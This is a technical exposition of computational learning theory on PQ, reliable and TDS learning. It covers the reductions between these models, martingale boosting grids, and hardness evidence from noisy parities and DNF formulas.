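**Each round removes little of P.** Training points from the slice make up half of the dataset. If such a point has the true label 0 and c labels it 1, then it is a false positive. The reliable learner keeps the total rate of false positives to ε/(2M), so

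½ · Pr[c(x) = 1 and f(x) = 0, given h(x) = 0] ≤ ε/(2M),

where x is a random point from P. Hence each round rejects at most a fraction ε/M of P from among the points that h labels correctly. Every round that rejects anything also shrinks the remaining test weight by a factor of at least 1 − ε/2, so there are at most M such rounds before less than ε is left. In total, the algorithm rejects at most ε of P among correctly labelled points, plus however many of the points that h gets wrong. The rejection rate on P is therefore at most ε plus the error of h on P.

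The loop finds the dangerous test points. On the artificial dataset, f has no false positives, because the training points have their true labels and all the test points have the label 1. So opt₊ is at most f's false negative rate, and the reliable learner's output c must have almost as few false negatives as f. The share of the remaining test points that c labels 1 is therefore at least as large as the share f labels 1, up to ε/M. If the loop stops because c labels fewer than ε/2 of them 1, then f labels at most ε/2 + ε/M of them 1, which is at most ε for small ε. If it stops because little of Q is left, the errors there are at most ε.

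Training h to an error of at most ε/4 on P and dicing both slices with ε/4 in place of ε gives a PQ learner. Each slice contributes at most ε/4 to the error on Q and at most ε/2 to the rejection rate on P. The proof assumes that the stopping rules use exact probabilities, but sample estimates suffice with small changes to the constants.

The running time is polynomial but not small. For ε = 0.1, the formula allows up to 295 rounds in each slice, and each round requires an accuracy of about 0.00004.

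### Why the slicing is necessary

A simpler method, which trains one function to label points from P as 0 and points from Q as 1 and then rejects whatever it labels 1, fails for homogeneous halfspaces in the four-point example from the first section. There, P is uniform on ±u and Q on ±u and ±v, so the function would have to keep ±u and reject ±v. A homogeneous halfspace always gives opposite points opposite labels, so it would keep one of v and −v and reject one of u and −u.

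Slicing puts opposite points in different slices. Suppose h labels u and v 1, and −u and −v 0. The slice with h(x) = 0 then contains only −u and −v. In its first dataset, half of the weight is on −u with the label 0 (from P), and a quarter each is on −u and −v with the label 1 (from Q). No function can fit these data perfectly, because −u appears with both labels. But a homogeneous halfspace can label −u 0 and −v 1, which gives no false positives and a false negative rate of 1/4. No function without false positives does better, so the reliable learner finds this labelling, and the algorithm rejects −v. In the next round only −u remains, and the learner has to label it 0, so the loop stops. In the other slice, the algorithm rejects v in the same way.

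Rejectron handles this example without slicing, because it searches for a function that disagrees with h instead of one that separates P from Q. A halfspace that agrees with h on ±u and disagrees with it on ±v rejects both bad points at once. The drawback is that the flipped labels include both 0s and 1s, so the noise is no longer one-sided.

### From PQ learning back to reliable learning

Kalai and Kanade give the reverse reduction, which turns any PQ learner for C into a reliable learner for C. The reliable learner in Slice-and-Dice therefore cannot, in general, be replaced by something weaker, such as a PAC learner.

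The reduction builds a positive reliable learner from noisy labelled data from D, using the points with label 0 as P and the points with label 1 as Q. (If either label is very rare, a constant hypothesis is good enough.) Let c* be the function in C that achieves opt₊. It has no false positives, so it labels everything in P 0. The training points with their label 0 therefore look exactly like noiseless data labelled by c*, and the PQ guarantee applies with f = c*, even though c* is unknown.

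The PQ learner returns a hypothesis h and a selector. The final classifier outputs 0 where the selector accepts and h(x) = 0, and outputs 1 everywhere else, including where the selector abstains. Its mistakes are easy to count:

- A false positive is a point from P that the selector rejects or that h accepts and labels 1. These have probability at most the rejection rate on P plus the error on P.
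- A false negative is a point from Q that gets the label 0. Either c* labels it 0 too, which accounts for at most opt₊, or h disagrees with c* on an accepted point from Q, which the PQ guarantee limits.

Bounding the false positives requires bounding the error on P, so we need the even mixture of P and Q from the first section. Running the PQ learner with accuracy ε/4 on this mixture limits the errors on P and Q to ε/2 each, and the rejection rate on P to ε/4. The false positive rate is then at most 3ε/4, and the false negative rate at most opt₊ + ε/2. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced this trick and show that it extends to several test distributions. Running the learner with accuracy ε/(k + 1) on an equal mixture of P and k test distributions keeps its error below ε on each of them.

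### Between PAC and agnostic learning

PQ learning is at least as hard as PAC learning. With the equal mixture, a PQ learner accepts and correctly labels nearly all of P, so labeling the rejected points arbitrarily gives a PAC hypothesis. PQ learning is also no harder than agnostic learning, since it is equivalent to reliable learning. Two simple classes, parities and *conjunctions* (functions that output 1 exactly when certain bits are all 1), suggest that PQ learning is strictly harder than PAC learning and strictly easier than agnostic learning.

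| Class | PAC | PQ or reliable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parities | efficient | efficient | would solve learning parity with noise |
| Conjunctions | efficient | would give efficient PAC learning of DNF formulas | would give efficient PAC learning of DNF formulas |

A parity labels a bit string 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. It is linear when we add inputs bit by bit modulo 2, so the label of x + x′ is the sum modulo 2 of the labels of x and x′. Suppose the training data contain 110 with label 1 and 011 with label 0. Then their sum, 101, must have label 1. But the data don't determine the label of 100, which is not a sum of training points. The parity of the first bit and the parity of the last two bits both fit the data, but they disagree on 100.

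Kalai and Kanade's PQ learner therefore accepts exactly the points that are sums of training points, which form the span of the training data. It labels them with any parity that fits the training data, which Gaussian elimination finds quickly. Every accepted point gets its correct label, so the error on Q is 0 for any Q. Unusually for a PQ learner, it doesn't use the unlabelled test data.

The rejection rate is harder to bound. With enough training examples, every parity that fits them has an error of at most ε/2 on P. A parity chosen at random from these is wrong with probability exactly 1/2 on any point outside the span, so its expected error on P is half the probability that a point from P falls outside the span. That expected error is at most ε/2, so the rejection rate is at most ε.

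Combining this with the reverse reduction gives a simple positive reliable learner for parities. It labels x as 0 if x is in the span of the examples labeled 0, and as 1 otherwise. Any parity without false positives must label this whole span 0, so it makes at least as many false negatives as the learner does.

The method fails when there is noise on both labels. If each label is wrong independently with probability 10%, a sum of 50 labels is correct with probability ½ + ½ · 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.500007. Finding a parity from such data is called *learning parity with noise*. An agnostic learner for parities would solve this problem, because random noise is one kind of noise it must handle.

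Without noise, conjunctions are among the easiest classes to learn. The learner keeps every bit that is 1 in all the positive examples and drops the rest. But a single example wrongly labeled 1 can make this method drop bits that belong in the conjunction, and positive reliable learning allows such examples.

A *DNF formula* is an "or" of conjunctions, called terms, which may also require some bits to be 0. For example, "(bit 1 and bit 2) or (bit 3 and not bit 4)" has two terms. Whether polynomial-size DNF formulas can be PAC learned efficiently has been open since Valiant introduced the PAC model in 1984. Kalai and Kanade observe that an efficient positive reliable learner for conjunctions would settle this question, an argument Bshouty and Burroughs had made earlier.

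Suppose the true rule is a DNF formula φ with s terms, and that half of the examples are positive. (If the labels are clearly unbalanced, a constant function already does better than guessing.) A term of φ is 1 only where φ is 1, so no term has any false positives. Every positive example satisfies at least one of the s terms, so some term covers at least a fraction 1/s of them, or 1/(2s) of all examples. Hence

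opt₊ ≤ 1/2 − 1/(2s).

Running the reliable learner with accuracy 1/(8s) then gives a hypothesis whose total error is at most

1/(8s) + 1/2 − 1/(2s) + 1/(8s) = 1/2 − 1/(4s).

With 20 terms, the error is at most 48.75%, only slightly better than random guessing, but boosting can reduce it if a small advantage is available for every distribution. Boosting repeatedly gives more weight to the examples that earlier hypotheses got wrong, trains a new hypothesis, and combines them all by a weighted vote. With an advantage of 1/(4s), the standard AdaBoost analysis shows that about 8s² · ln(1/ε) rounds are enough to bring the training error down to ε. For 20 terms and ε = 0.01 this is about 14,700 rounds, which is slow but polynomial. To handle negated bits, one can append the negation of every bit to the input and treat the result as an ordinary conjunction over twice as many bits.

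When the two reductions are combined, a PQ learner for conjunctions faces a training distribution P consisting of the negative examples of φ and a test distribution Q consisting of the positive ones. All the training labels are 0, and every term of φ is consistent with them. The learner must therefore reject, or label 1, nearly all test points that satisfy the best term, even though no training example satisfies that term.

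Conjunctions are a special case of halfspaces, so this obstacle also applies to distribution-free PQ learning of halfspaces. A later equivalence theorem by Klivans and colleagues extends it to distribution-free TDS learning of halfspaces.

Some other evidence doesn't depend on either problem. Kanade and Thaler gave a reliable learner for majorities on b bits that runs in time about 2^√b, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. When Kalai and Kanade wrote in 2021, every known agnostic learner for majorities took time exponential in b.

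### Are the two underlying problems still open?

Both problems appear to be open as of early December 2026. Proving that either has no efficient algorithm would also prove P ≠ NP, so the only evidence of hardness is conditional results and failed attempts to find efficient algorithms.

*Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (September 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for noisy parities as an open question. The best general methods, due to Blum, Kalai and Wasserman and to Lyubashevsky, take only slightly less than exponential time. For b bits, the Blum, Kalai and Wasserman method takes time about 2^(b/log b). *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) extends such guarantees to the harder task of certifying that no parity fits the data well, but does not improve on their speed. Even a very low noise rate doesn't seem to make the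 problem easy. According to *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026), no polynomial-time algorithm is known when the fraction of wrong labels is of order (log² b)/b. Cryptographers still rely on the problem's difficulty, and *Beyond LWE* (October 2026) discusses it as a possible foundation for encryption that resists quantum computers.

In May 2026, Klivans and colleagues called efficient PAC learning of DNF formulas a long-standing open problem. The fastest known algorithm for arbitrary distributions, by Klivans and Servedio, takes time 2^O(b^(1/3)), and *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026) notes that nobody has improved on it in over two decades. Jackson's method, described in *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026), is efficient for uniformly distributed inputs, but it relies on membership queries, meaning that the learner can ask for the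 label of any point it chooses. The boosting argument needs a learner for arbitrary distributions, so a method like Jackson's isn't enough.

Some hardness results for DNF formulas don't rule out a PQ learner for conjunctions, because they apply only to proper learners, which must output a DNF formula. Boosting outputs a weighted vote instead. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) surveys these results, which show that no efficient algorithm can properly learn DNF formulas unless NP = RP, that is, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

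The results that apply to every kind of output depend on stronger assumptions, which *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) collects. One is that no efficient algorithm can certify that typical random K-SAT formulas, logical formulas built from random clauses of K variables, have no solution. Another is that certain very simple pseudorandom generators are secure. A 2025 result instead assumes that noisy parities are hard to learn when each example involves only a few bits. Under this assumption, the two gaps are no longer independent, because the hardness of one noisy parity problem implies that DNF formulas are hard to learn and therefore that conjunctions are hard to PQ learn.

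Assumptions of this sort can fail. According to *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026), OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. This was the widely held belief that 3-SAT, satisfiability with three variables per clause, takes exponential time in the worst case. The disproof does not by itself give a polynomial-time algorithm for DNF formulas or noisy parities. Neither problem appears among the titles in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Lance Fortnow's index of the theoretical computer science results OpenAI released up to October 7.

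## Can a learner that rejects only whole test sets be made to reject single points?

A TDS learner can be made to reject single points if it works for every training distribution P. Klivans and colleagues proved this in their equivalence paper at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory. Their reduction turns a TDS learner for a concept class C, with accuracy ε and failure probability 0.01, into a PQ learner for C whose error on Q and rejection rate on P are both at most a constant times ε. The reduction is black-box, meaning that it runs the TDS learner on samples it constructs and uses only the resulting verdicts and classifiers. If the TDS learner needs m examples, the number of runs is polynomial in m, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

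A TDS learner's rejection is a single bit about a whole test set, so it isn't obvious how to use it to reject single points. If we give the learner a test set made of copies of a point x, it may reject the set for every x, because completeness guarantees acceptance only for test sets drawn from P. If we instead mix x into a sample from P, the learner may accept whatever x is, because one unusual point may not be enough to cause a rejection.

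The earlier threshold example shows the second problem. P is uniform on [0, 1], Q is uniform on [0, 2], and every training label is 0. One TDS learner for ε = 0.1 draws 300 training points and 100 test points. When all the training labels are 0, it rejects if more than three test points lie above the largest training point, and otherwise accepts and labels everything 0. This learner meets both requirements. If more than 10% of Q lies above the largest training point, it accepts with probability below 0.8%. If Q = P, it rejects with probability below 0.4%. But if one test point comes from (1, 2] and the other 99 come from P, that one point almost never changes whether the learner accepts.

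### From a rejected sample to a test on one point

If the learner nearly always accepts samples from P and Q, the PQ learner uses the resulting classifier and rejects nothing.

Suppose instead that the learner rejects with probability at least 2%. By completeness, it would reject with probability at most 1% if the test points came from P. Its verdict therefore distinguishes between m points drawn from P and m drawn from Q, though the rejection probabilities may differ by only one percentage point. The reduction uses completeness only in this step, and only for Q = P, the case the definition covers.

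The next step is a *hybrid argument*, which replaces the test points from P by points from Q one at a time. Let a(i) be the probability that the learner accepts a test set with i points from Q and m − i points from P. Then

a(0) − a(m) = [a(0) − a(1)] + [a(1) − a(2)] + … + [a(m − 1) − a(m)].

At least one of these m differences must be as large as their average. At that step the two test sets differ in a single point, which comes from P in one and from Q in the other. If we fix the other m − 1 points and put x in the remaining place, the verdict becomes a test on x alone. This test is a *weak distinguisher*, which means it accepts a random point from P slightly more often than a random point from Q. The difference between the two acceptance probabilities is its *advantage*.

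In the threshold example, the first three replacements have almost no effect, since the learner accepts test sets with up to three high points. The sixth and seventh replacements have the largest effect, each lowering the acceptance probability by about 16 percentage points. This is because x affects the verdict only if exactly three of the other 99 points are high. The learner then accepts if x is low and rejects if x is high. So if the other points happen to include exactly three high ones, running the learner with x added is a test that accepts all of P and half of Q, which gives it an advantage of 1/2.

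In general the reduction has to search for a good choice. It uses a simple fact, the reverse Markov inequality: if a quantity never exceeds 1 and has an average of a > 0, then it is at least a/2 with probability at least a/2. Otherwise its average would be below a/2 + a/2. The search in Klivans and colleagues has three stages:

1. **Fix the training set.** The gap of 0.01 is an average over random training sets, so a random training set has a gap of at least 0.005 with probability at least 0.005. The algorithm tries a constant times log(1/δ) training sets, estimates each gap to within 0.001, and keeps one whose estimate is at least 0.004. Its true gap is then at least 0.003.
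2. **Find the position.** Some replacement accounts for a drop of at least 0.003/m. The proof uses the rounder figure of 1/(500m). Since the algorithm doesn't know which replacement this is, it tries all m.
3. **Fix the other test points.** At the right position, a random choice of the other m − 1 points leaves an advantage of at least 1/(1000m) with probability at least 1/(1000m). The algorithm tries on the order of m·log(1/δ) choices, estimates each advantage to within 1/(100,000m), and keeps one whose estimate is at least 1/(2000m).

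For m = 100, the guaranteed advantage is just under 0.000005. The test might accept 50.0005% of P and 50% of Q. If we use Hoeffding's inequality to choose the sample size, measuring such a small difference as accurately as the proof requires takes more than 10¹⁴ points from each distribution for every candidate test.

A more careful proof could improve these constants, but no proof can avoid the factor of 1/m in general. Suppose Q produces a point from P with probability 1 − 1/m, and otherwise a new point z that P never produces. With m = 100, a sample of 100 points from Q contains z with probability 63%, so a learner that rejects whenever it sees z rejects 63% of samples from Q and none from P. But the total variation distance between P and Q is only 1/m, and the advantage of a test on one point can't exceed this distance.

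Similar hybrid arguments appeared earlier in work on *learning via refutation*, by Vadhan in 2017 and by Kothari and Livni in 2018. Kothari and Livni started with an algorithm that distinguishes datasets whose labels some function in a class predicts better than chance from datasets whose labels are purely random. They used a hybrid argument to turn this algorithm into a weak learner, then applied standard boosting. The hybrid argument also works with a TDS learner, but the boosting step does not.

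### Why ordinary boosting gets stuck

Ideally, boosting the weak distinguishers would give one classifier that reliably classifies points as coming from P or Q. This classifier would be a good selector. It would accept nearly all points from P and reject nearly all points from Q, so the hypothesis h would hardly matter.

AdaBoost shifts weight to misclassified points after each round, which turns P and Q into new distributions P′ and Q′. If the TDS learner rejects on P′ and Q′, the hybrid argument gives another weak distinguisher, and boosting continues. But if the learner accepts, it returns a classifier that is accurate on Q′ instead. Boosting then has no weak distinguisher for the next round, and, as Klivans and colleagues point out, the classifier may be very inaccurate on Q.

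In the threshold example, the test points in [0, 1] are the ones a distinguisher misclassifies as training points, so AdaBoost gives them more weight. Once nearly all the weight of Q′ lies in [0, 1], the TDS learner accepts and labels everything 0. This labeling is accurate on Q′ but may be wrong on half of Q, because every point in (1, 2] may have label 1.

An acceptance would be useful if it applied to a definite part of the input space, because the PQ learner could then use the accepted classifier there and continue on the rest. This calls for a boosting algorithm that divides up the inputs as it runs.

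### A grid of small tests

Long and Servedio (2005), in *Martingale Boosting*, had designed such an algorithm for a different purpose, making boosting tolerate random label errors. The algorithm builds a *branching program*, a network of tests through which each point follows a path.

The nodes form a triangular grid with L levels, where level t has t nodes. Every point starts at the single node on level 1. Each node applies a test to the point, which then moves down one level, to the right if the test accepts it (meaning that it looks like a point from P) and to the left if not. A left turn followed by a right turn leads to the same node as a right turn followed by a left turn, so a point's position on a level depends only on how many tests have accepted it. The grid therefore has only L(L + 1)/2 nodes, while a tree with a separate node for each path would have about 2^L.

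The algorithm builds the grid from the top down. For each node N, let P_N and Q_N be P and Q restricted to the points that reach N. The algorithm runs the TDS learner on labelled points from P_N and unlabelled points from Q_N. If the learner nearly always accepts, the node becomes a *leaf*, where paths end. Otherwise, the hybrid argument gives a weak distinguisher for P_N and Q_N, which becomes the node's test.

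A point's path depends on the point and on the random choices in the tests, but not on whether the point came from P or Q. Long and Servedio needed this property for noise tolerance, since a wrong label then can't send an example down the wrong path. It also means that the probability that x reaches a given node is the same under P and Q. For each x, these probabilities sum to 1 over the leaves. The total error on Q is therefore a sum over the leaves where the selector accepts. Each such leaf contributes the probability that a point from Q ends there times the error on those points. A classifier with low error on Q_N adds little to the total, regardless of the errors at other leaves.

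Each node needs its own test. Freund's earlier Boost-by-Majority algorithm sends points through the same grid but trains only one weak classifier per level, on a reweighted mixture of all the points at that level. An acceptance would therefore apply to the mixture and not to a node, as with AdaBoost.

### Balancing the tests

A weak distinguisher may accept most points from both distributions. If it accepts 90% of P_N and 80% of Q_N, then most points from both turn right, and after many levels they all end up on the same side. The grid can separate the two distributions only if more than half of P_N turns right and more than half of Q_N turns left.

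Long and Servedio fix this with a biased coin. Let r be the fraction of an even mixture of P_N and Q_N that gets the test's more common answer. The balanced test keeps the original answer with probability 1/(2r) and otherwise gives the less common answer. In the example, r = 0.85, so this probability is 0.588. After balancing, 52.9% of P_N and 47.1% of Q_N turn right.

In general, if the test accepts a fraction u of P_N and v of Q_N, and acceptance is the more common answer, then r = (u + v)/2 and the balanced fractions are

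u/(2r) = 1/2 + (u − v)/(4r) and v/(2r) = 1/2 − (u − v)/(4r).

Since r is at most 1, a test with advantage α becomes one that sends P_N to the right and Q_N to the left, each with probability at least 1/2 + α/4. The same holds if rejection is the more common answer.

An implementation of the reduction should use the coin from Long and Servedio, because the formula in the 2026 paper appears to contain a slip. Suppose the test accepts a fraction q of the mixture, and let b be whichever of 0 and 1 is closer to q. The 2026 paper gives the probability of keeping the answer as 1/(1 + 2|b − q|). For q = 0.9, this leaves a test that still accepts 75% of the mixture.

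### The threshold example in the grid

At the first node of the threshold example, a good distinguisher accepts every point in [0, 1] and rejects every point in (1, 2]. It accepts three quarters of the mixture, so the coin flip keeps an acceptance with probability 2/3. Points in [0, 1] then go right with probability 2/3 and left with probability 1/3, while points in (1, 2] always go left.

Only points in [0, 1] reach the right-hand node on level 2, and they are uniformly distributed whether they came from P or Q. The TDS learner accepts, so this node becomes a leaf where the hypothesis correctly labels every point 0.

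The left-hand node receives a third of P and two thirds of Q. Three quarters of the points from Q at this node lie in (1, 2], so the learner rejects again, and the same distinguisher works as the test. This time the coin keeps the distinguisher's answer with probability 4/5. Points in [0, 1] turn left with probability 1/5, so their chance of turning left twice is 1/15. Their chance of turning left every time falls to 1/255 after the third test and 1/65,535 after the fourth. Points that turn right at any stage reach a node where P_N and Q_N are identical, and the learner accepts there.

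After four tests, the leftmost node contains only 0.0015% of P, together with all of (1, 2]. The algorithm continues until this node's share of P is so small that abstaining there rejects almost no points from P. The resulting selector is nearly the ideal one, which predicts on [0, 1] and abstains on (1, 2], although the TDS learner never accepted or rejected an individual point.

### Where the paths end

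A path can end in three ways.

First, the algorithm may reach a node that points from P or Q almost never reach. To sample from P_N, it draws points from P until enough of them reach the node, which takes too long if few do. So it estimates the probability of reaching each node under P and under Q to within ε/(4L(L + 1)), and turns the node into a leaf if either estimate is below 3ε/(4L(L + 1)). If the estimate for P is low, the selector abstains there, which adds little to the rejection rate on P. If the estimate for Q is low, the selector accepts, which adds little to the error on Q even if the hypothesis is useless. The true probability at such a leaf is at most ε/(L(L + 1)), and the grid has L(L + 1)/2 nodes, so all these leaves together add at most ε/2 to the rejection rate and at most ε/2 to the error.

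Second, the TDS learner may accept. The algorithm estimates the learner's acceptance probability to within 0.01 and treats the node as accepting if the estimate is at least 0.95. If the estimate is lower, the learner rejects with probability at least 4%, which is more than the hybrid argument requires. At an accepting leaf, the selector predicts by majority vote over several runs of the learner.

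Third, testing of a point may continue through the last level. If about half or more of the tests accepted the point, the selector then predicts. Otherwise, it abstains.

The table adds up the contributions. The next two subsections derive the bounds for the last level and for the majority vote.

| Where the path ends | Selector | Added to rejection rate on P | Added to error on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
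| Node that P rarely reaches | abstains | ε/2 | 0 |
| Node that Q rarely reaches | predicts | 0 | ε/2 |
| Node where the TDS learner accepts | predicts | 0 | 4ε |
| Last level, left half | abstains | ε/2 | 0 |
| Last level, right half | predicts | 0 | ε/2 |
| Total | | ε | 5ε |

The reduction therefore needs a TDS learner with accuracy 0.002 to meet the PQ definition with accuracy 0.01. Klivans and colleagues use slightly cruder bounds and state only that both totals are O(ε).

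On the right half of the last level, and wherever points from Q rarely arrive, the hypothesis is the constant 1, so it may be wrong on every point from P that ends there. The PQ definition permits this because it limits errors only on Q. A user who also wants few errors on P can run the reduction on an even mixture of P and Q in place of Q, as in the first section. A point from the mixture then reaches each node with at least half the probability that a point from P does, so points from the mixture can't be rare at a node that points from P often reach.

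### Why most points end on the correct side

At every node with a test, a random point from P_N goes right with probability at least 1/2 + α/4, so its position follows a random walk with a slight drift to the right. A point from Q drifts left in the same way. Over enough levels, the drift outweighs the random variation.

The turns are not independent, because each node has its own test. The bound also holds only on average over the points that reach a node, so every test might send a particular point from P left. The usual bounds for independent coin tosses therefore don't apply. Long and Servedio use Azuma's inequality, which requires only that the expected next step, given the current position, goes in the right direction. The position minus the guaranteed drift is then a submartingale, which explains the name of their method.

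In the full version of that paper, Long and Servedio (2008) show that a random point from P ends in the left half of the last level with probability at most exp(−α²L/32). The bound for Q and the right half is the same. Both are at most ε/2 if

L = 32·ln(2/ε)/α².

Klivans and colleagues can add accepting leaves to the grid without changing the analysis, because the proof treats a point that stops at a leaf as if it continued down the grid, with its path decided by coin tosses with the right bias. This imagined walk satisfies the same bound, and it agrees with the real one for every point that reaches the last level.

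The formula assumes that the algorithm knows r exactly at each node. If it estimates r from a sample instead, the drift weakens by at most another factor of two, so L grows by at most a factor of four.

### Making an accepting learner more reliable

A single run of the TDS learner can fail with probability 0.01, and the grid may have many accepting leaves, so each leaf needs a much lower failure probability. Choosing the best of several runs would require labels from Q, so Klivans and colleagues use a majority vote instead in the paper that introduced TDS learning. They prove that a TDS learner with failure probability 0.1 can be turned into one with any failure probability δ by repeating it on the order of log(1/(εδ)) times. The new learner rejects if most runs reject, and otherwise outputs the majority vote of the classifiers from accepting runs. This increases the error bound from ε to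 4ε.

At an accepting leaf, the learner accepts with probability at least 94%. The probability that it accepts and outputs a classifier with error above ε on Q_N is at most 1%. So at least 98.9% of accepting runs output a classifier with error at most ε on Q_N.

A point is *difficult* if a random good classifier mislabels it with probability above 1/3. Good classifiers have an average error of at most ε, so difficult points make up at most 3ε of Q_N, but the vote may be wrong on all of them.

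On any other point, the classifier from a random accepting run is correct with probability at least 0.989 × 2/3, or about 66%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote of k such classifiers is wrong on this point with probability at most about exp(−0.05k). The same bound holds for the vote's expected error over these points, so by Markov's inequality the error exceeds ε with probability at most about exp(−0.05k)/ε. For ε = 0.01 and a failure probability of 5%, about 150 accepting runs are enough. The reduction needs a far smaller failure probability at each leaf, but the number of runs grows only logarithmically as that probability shrinks.

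The total error is at most 3ε + ε = 4ε. Voting can increase the error. Suppose a region has weight 1.9ε and each run mislabels each point in it with probability 52%, independently of the other runs. A typical classifier then has error 0.988ε, but a majority vote over enough runs is wrong on nearly the whole region, so its error is close to 1.9ε.

### Where the proof needs every P

The reduction runs the TDS learner on P_N rather than P, so a guarantee that holds only for P isn't enough. The labels still follow the same function f in C, so the data remain realizable.

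The TDS learner doesn't always have to work for every P. Restricting a distribution preserves any property that holds for all its points. For example, if P lies inside a ball, so does every P_N. Klivans and colleagues note that a TDS learner for all distributions inside the ball therefore gives a PQ learner for the same distributions.

Since any PQ learner can also be turned into a TDS learner, the two models are computationally equivalent when P is arbitrary. Known obstacles to PQ learning are therefore obstacles to TDS learning too, which matters particularly for halfspaces.

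### Noisy labels

A version of the reduction also works in the agnostic setting, where the guarantees depend on λ, the lowest combined error of any function in C on P and Q. Suppose a TDS learner, when it accepts, has an error of at most a constant times λ, plus ε. The user chooses a rejection allowance η, and the resulting PQ learner has a rejection rate on P of order η + ε and an error on Q of order λ/η + ε.

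The division by η comes from nodes that receive much more of Q than of P. If a node N receives 0.1% of P and 50% of Q, a function that mislabels only 0.1% of P can be wrong on everything from P_N. The training data at N then provide little information about the labels of half the test points.

To limit this, the algorithm adds another kind of leaf. The selector abstains at a node if the estimated probability of reaching it under P is at most η times that under Q. Together, these leaves reject at most about an η fraction of P. At every remaining node, Q is less than about 1/η times as common as P, so an error under P can grow by at most that factor under Q. Summing over the accepting leaves gives a bound of λ/η.

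For example, if λ = 0.04% and η = 2%, then λ/η is also 2%, before constant factors. No PQ learner that rejects at most η of P can do better than order λ/η, even with unlimited data and time, so only the constants can be improved. Setting η = √λ makes both quantities about √λ, which matches the square-root limit of Goldwasser and colleagues in the first section.

Rejectron already gives agnostic PQ learning from an exact ERM solver. The new reduction has weaker requirements, since the TDS learner's error may be several times the best possible and its classifier doesn't have to belong to C.

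### What the finished selector contains

To decide whether to abstain on x, the selector sends x through the grid. At each node, it puts x among that node's m − 1 stored test points, runs the TDS learner on them with the stored training set, and tosses the balancing coin. The selector must therefore contain the TDS learner's code, along with up to m − 1 test points and a training set for every node. A typical selector from Rejectron consists only of h and at most 1/ε other functions from C.

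The coin tosses also make the selector and the hypothesis random, so the same x may get a prediction one time and an abstention the next. The bounds on error and rejection are averages over both the coin tosses and x. To make the outcome for each x consistent, one can toss all the coins once in advance and reuse the results for every point. The bounds then hold on average over these tosses, so by Markov's inequality the error and the rejection rate each have probability at most 10% of exceeding ten times their bounds.

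### How much the reduction costs

The advantage α is of order 1/m, so there are on the order of m²·log(1/ε) levels and m⁴·log²(1/ε) nodes. Klivans and colleagues write the number of levels as L = C·m²·log(1/ε), without specifying the constant C. For m = 100 and ε = 0.01, this gives about 46,000·C levels and a billion times C² nodes.

Combining the two proofs gives a rough estimate of C. The hybrid argument guarantees an advantage of about 0.0000049. For that advantage, Long and Servedio's formula gives about 7 trillion levels, so C is about 150 million. The grid could have up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ nodes.

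Most of this comes from loose constants. Suppose every test had an advantage of 1/m, the most possible in the example with the new point z. Suppose also that we use the sharpest constant Long and Servedio mention for the random walk, which reduces L by a factor of four. The last column assumes that one run of the TDS learner takes a millisecond and that the point reaches the last level.

| m = 100, ε = 0.01 | Levels | Nodes, at most | Time to judge one point |
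|---|---|---|---|
| Constants from the proofs | 7 × 10¹² | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 220 years |
| Advantage 1/m, sharpest constant | 420,000 | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 7 minutes |

Building the grid is harder still. In the optimistic case, a node just above the threshold for rare nodes receives one point in 24 trillion, so the algorithm would need 24 trillion draws for each training point it keeps there. And m = 100 is too small for most TDS learners with ε = 0.01, because a sample of 100 points has a 37% chance of entirely missing a region that contains 1% of Q. With m = 1,000, the grid would have 100 times as many levels and 10,000 times as many nodes.

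For the agnostic version, Klivans and colleagues state a running time of about m⁶ times that of the TDS learner, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on ε and δ, plus a further polynomial term. The algorithm as written appears to take longer. To find a weak distinguisher, it tries m positions with about m choices of the other points, and tests each choice on about m² points. That is about m⁴ runs of the TDS learner per node, and there may be m⁴ nodes, which gives about m⁸ runs in total. This doesn't affect the theorem's main claim, since m⁸ is also polynomial, but the reduction is far from practical by either count. It is valuable because it shows that an efficient TDS learner for arbitrary P implies an efficient PQ learner. Someone who only wants to save data would do better with Rejectron, if exact ERM is feasible.

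Actual tests may be much better than the worst case, as in the threshold example, where four tests separated nearly all the points. The 2026 reduction uses the 2005 version of martingale boosting, which can't make good use of better tests because it fixes the number of levels in advance from the weakest advantage it might encounter. Long and Servedio later gave a variant that benefits from better tests, in *Adaptive Martingale Boosting*.

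## What does the equivalence mean for learning halfspaces?

Because a fast TDS learner for arbitrary P yields a fast PQ learner, any class that is hard to PQ learn is also hard to TDS learn. The simpler reduction, which counts abstentions, shows only that hardness of TDS learning implies hardness of PQ learning. The equivalence paper reverses the direction once, saying that TDS learning of conjunctions reduces to PQ learning of conjunctions, when its argument requires PQ learning to reduce to TDS learning.

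Klivans and colleagues apply the theorem to halfspaces. In ordinary PAC learning, a single halfspace can be learned in polynomial time by using linear programming to find one that fits the data. However, a distribution-free TDS learner for halfspaces with accuracy ε would also learn intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces, and nobody knows how to learn even intersections of two halfspaces in polynomial time.

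### From one halfspace to an intersection

An intersection of k halfspaces labels a point 1 if the point satisfies all k linear inequalities. With two inequalities in the plane, the points labelled 1 form a wedge. A point outside the wedge violates at least one inequality, but the learner cannot tell which from the label. Alman, Patel and Servedio (2026), in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, call this the credit assignment problem and describe it as the long-recognised source of the difficulty in learning these intersections.

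Klivans and colleagues obtain their result by combining two equivalences. A TDS learner gives a PQ learner, and by the theorem of Kalai and Kanade a PQ learner gives a reliable learner. The argument that led from conjunctions to DNF formulas, with halfspaces in place of terms, then gives a learner for unions of halfspaces. Swapping the labels turns unions into intersections. With the constants from the earlier proofs, a TDS learner for halfspaces with accuracy ε gives a learner for intersections of 1/(160ε) halfspaces.

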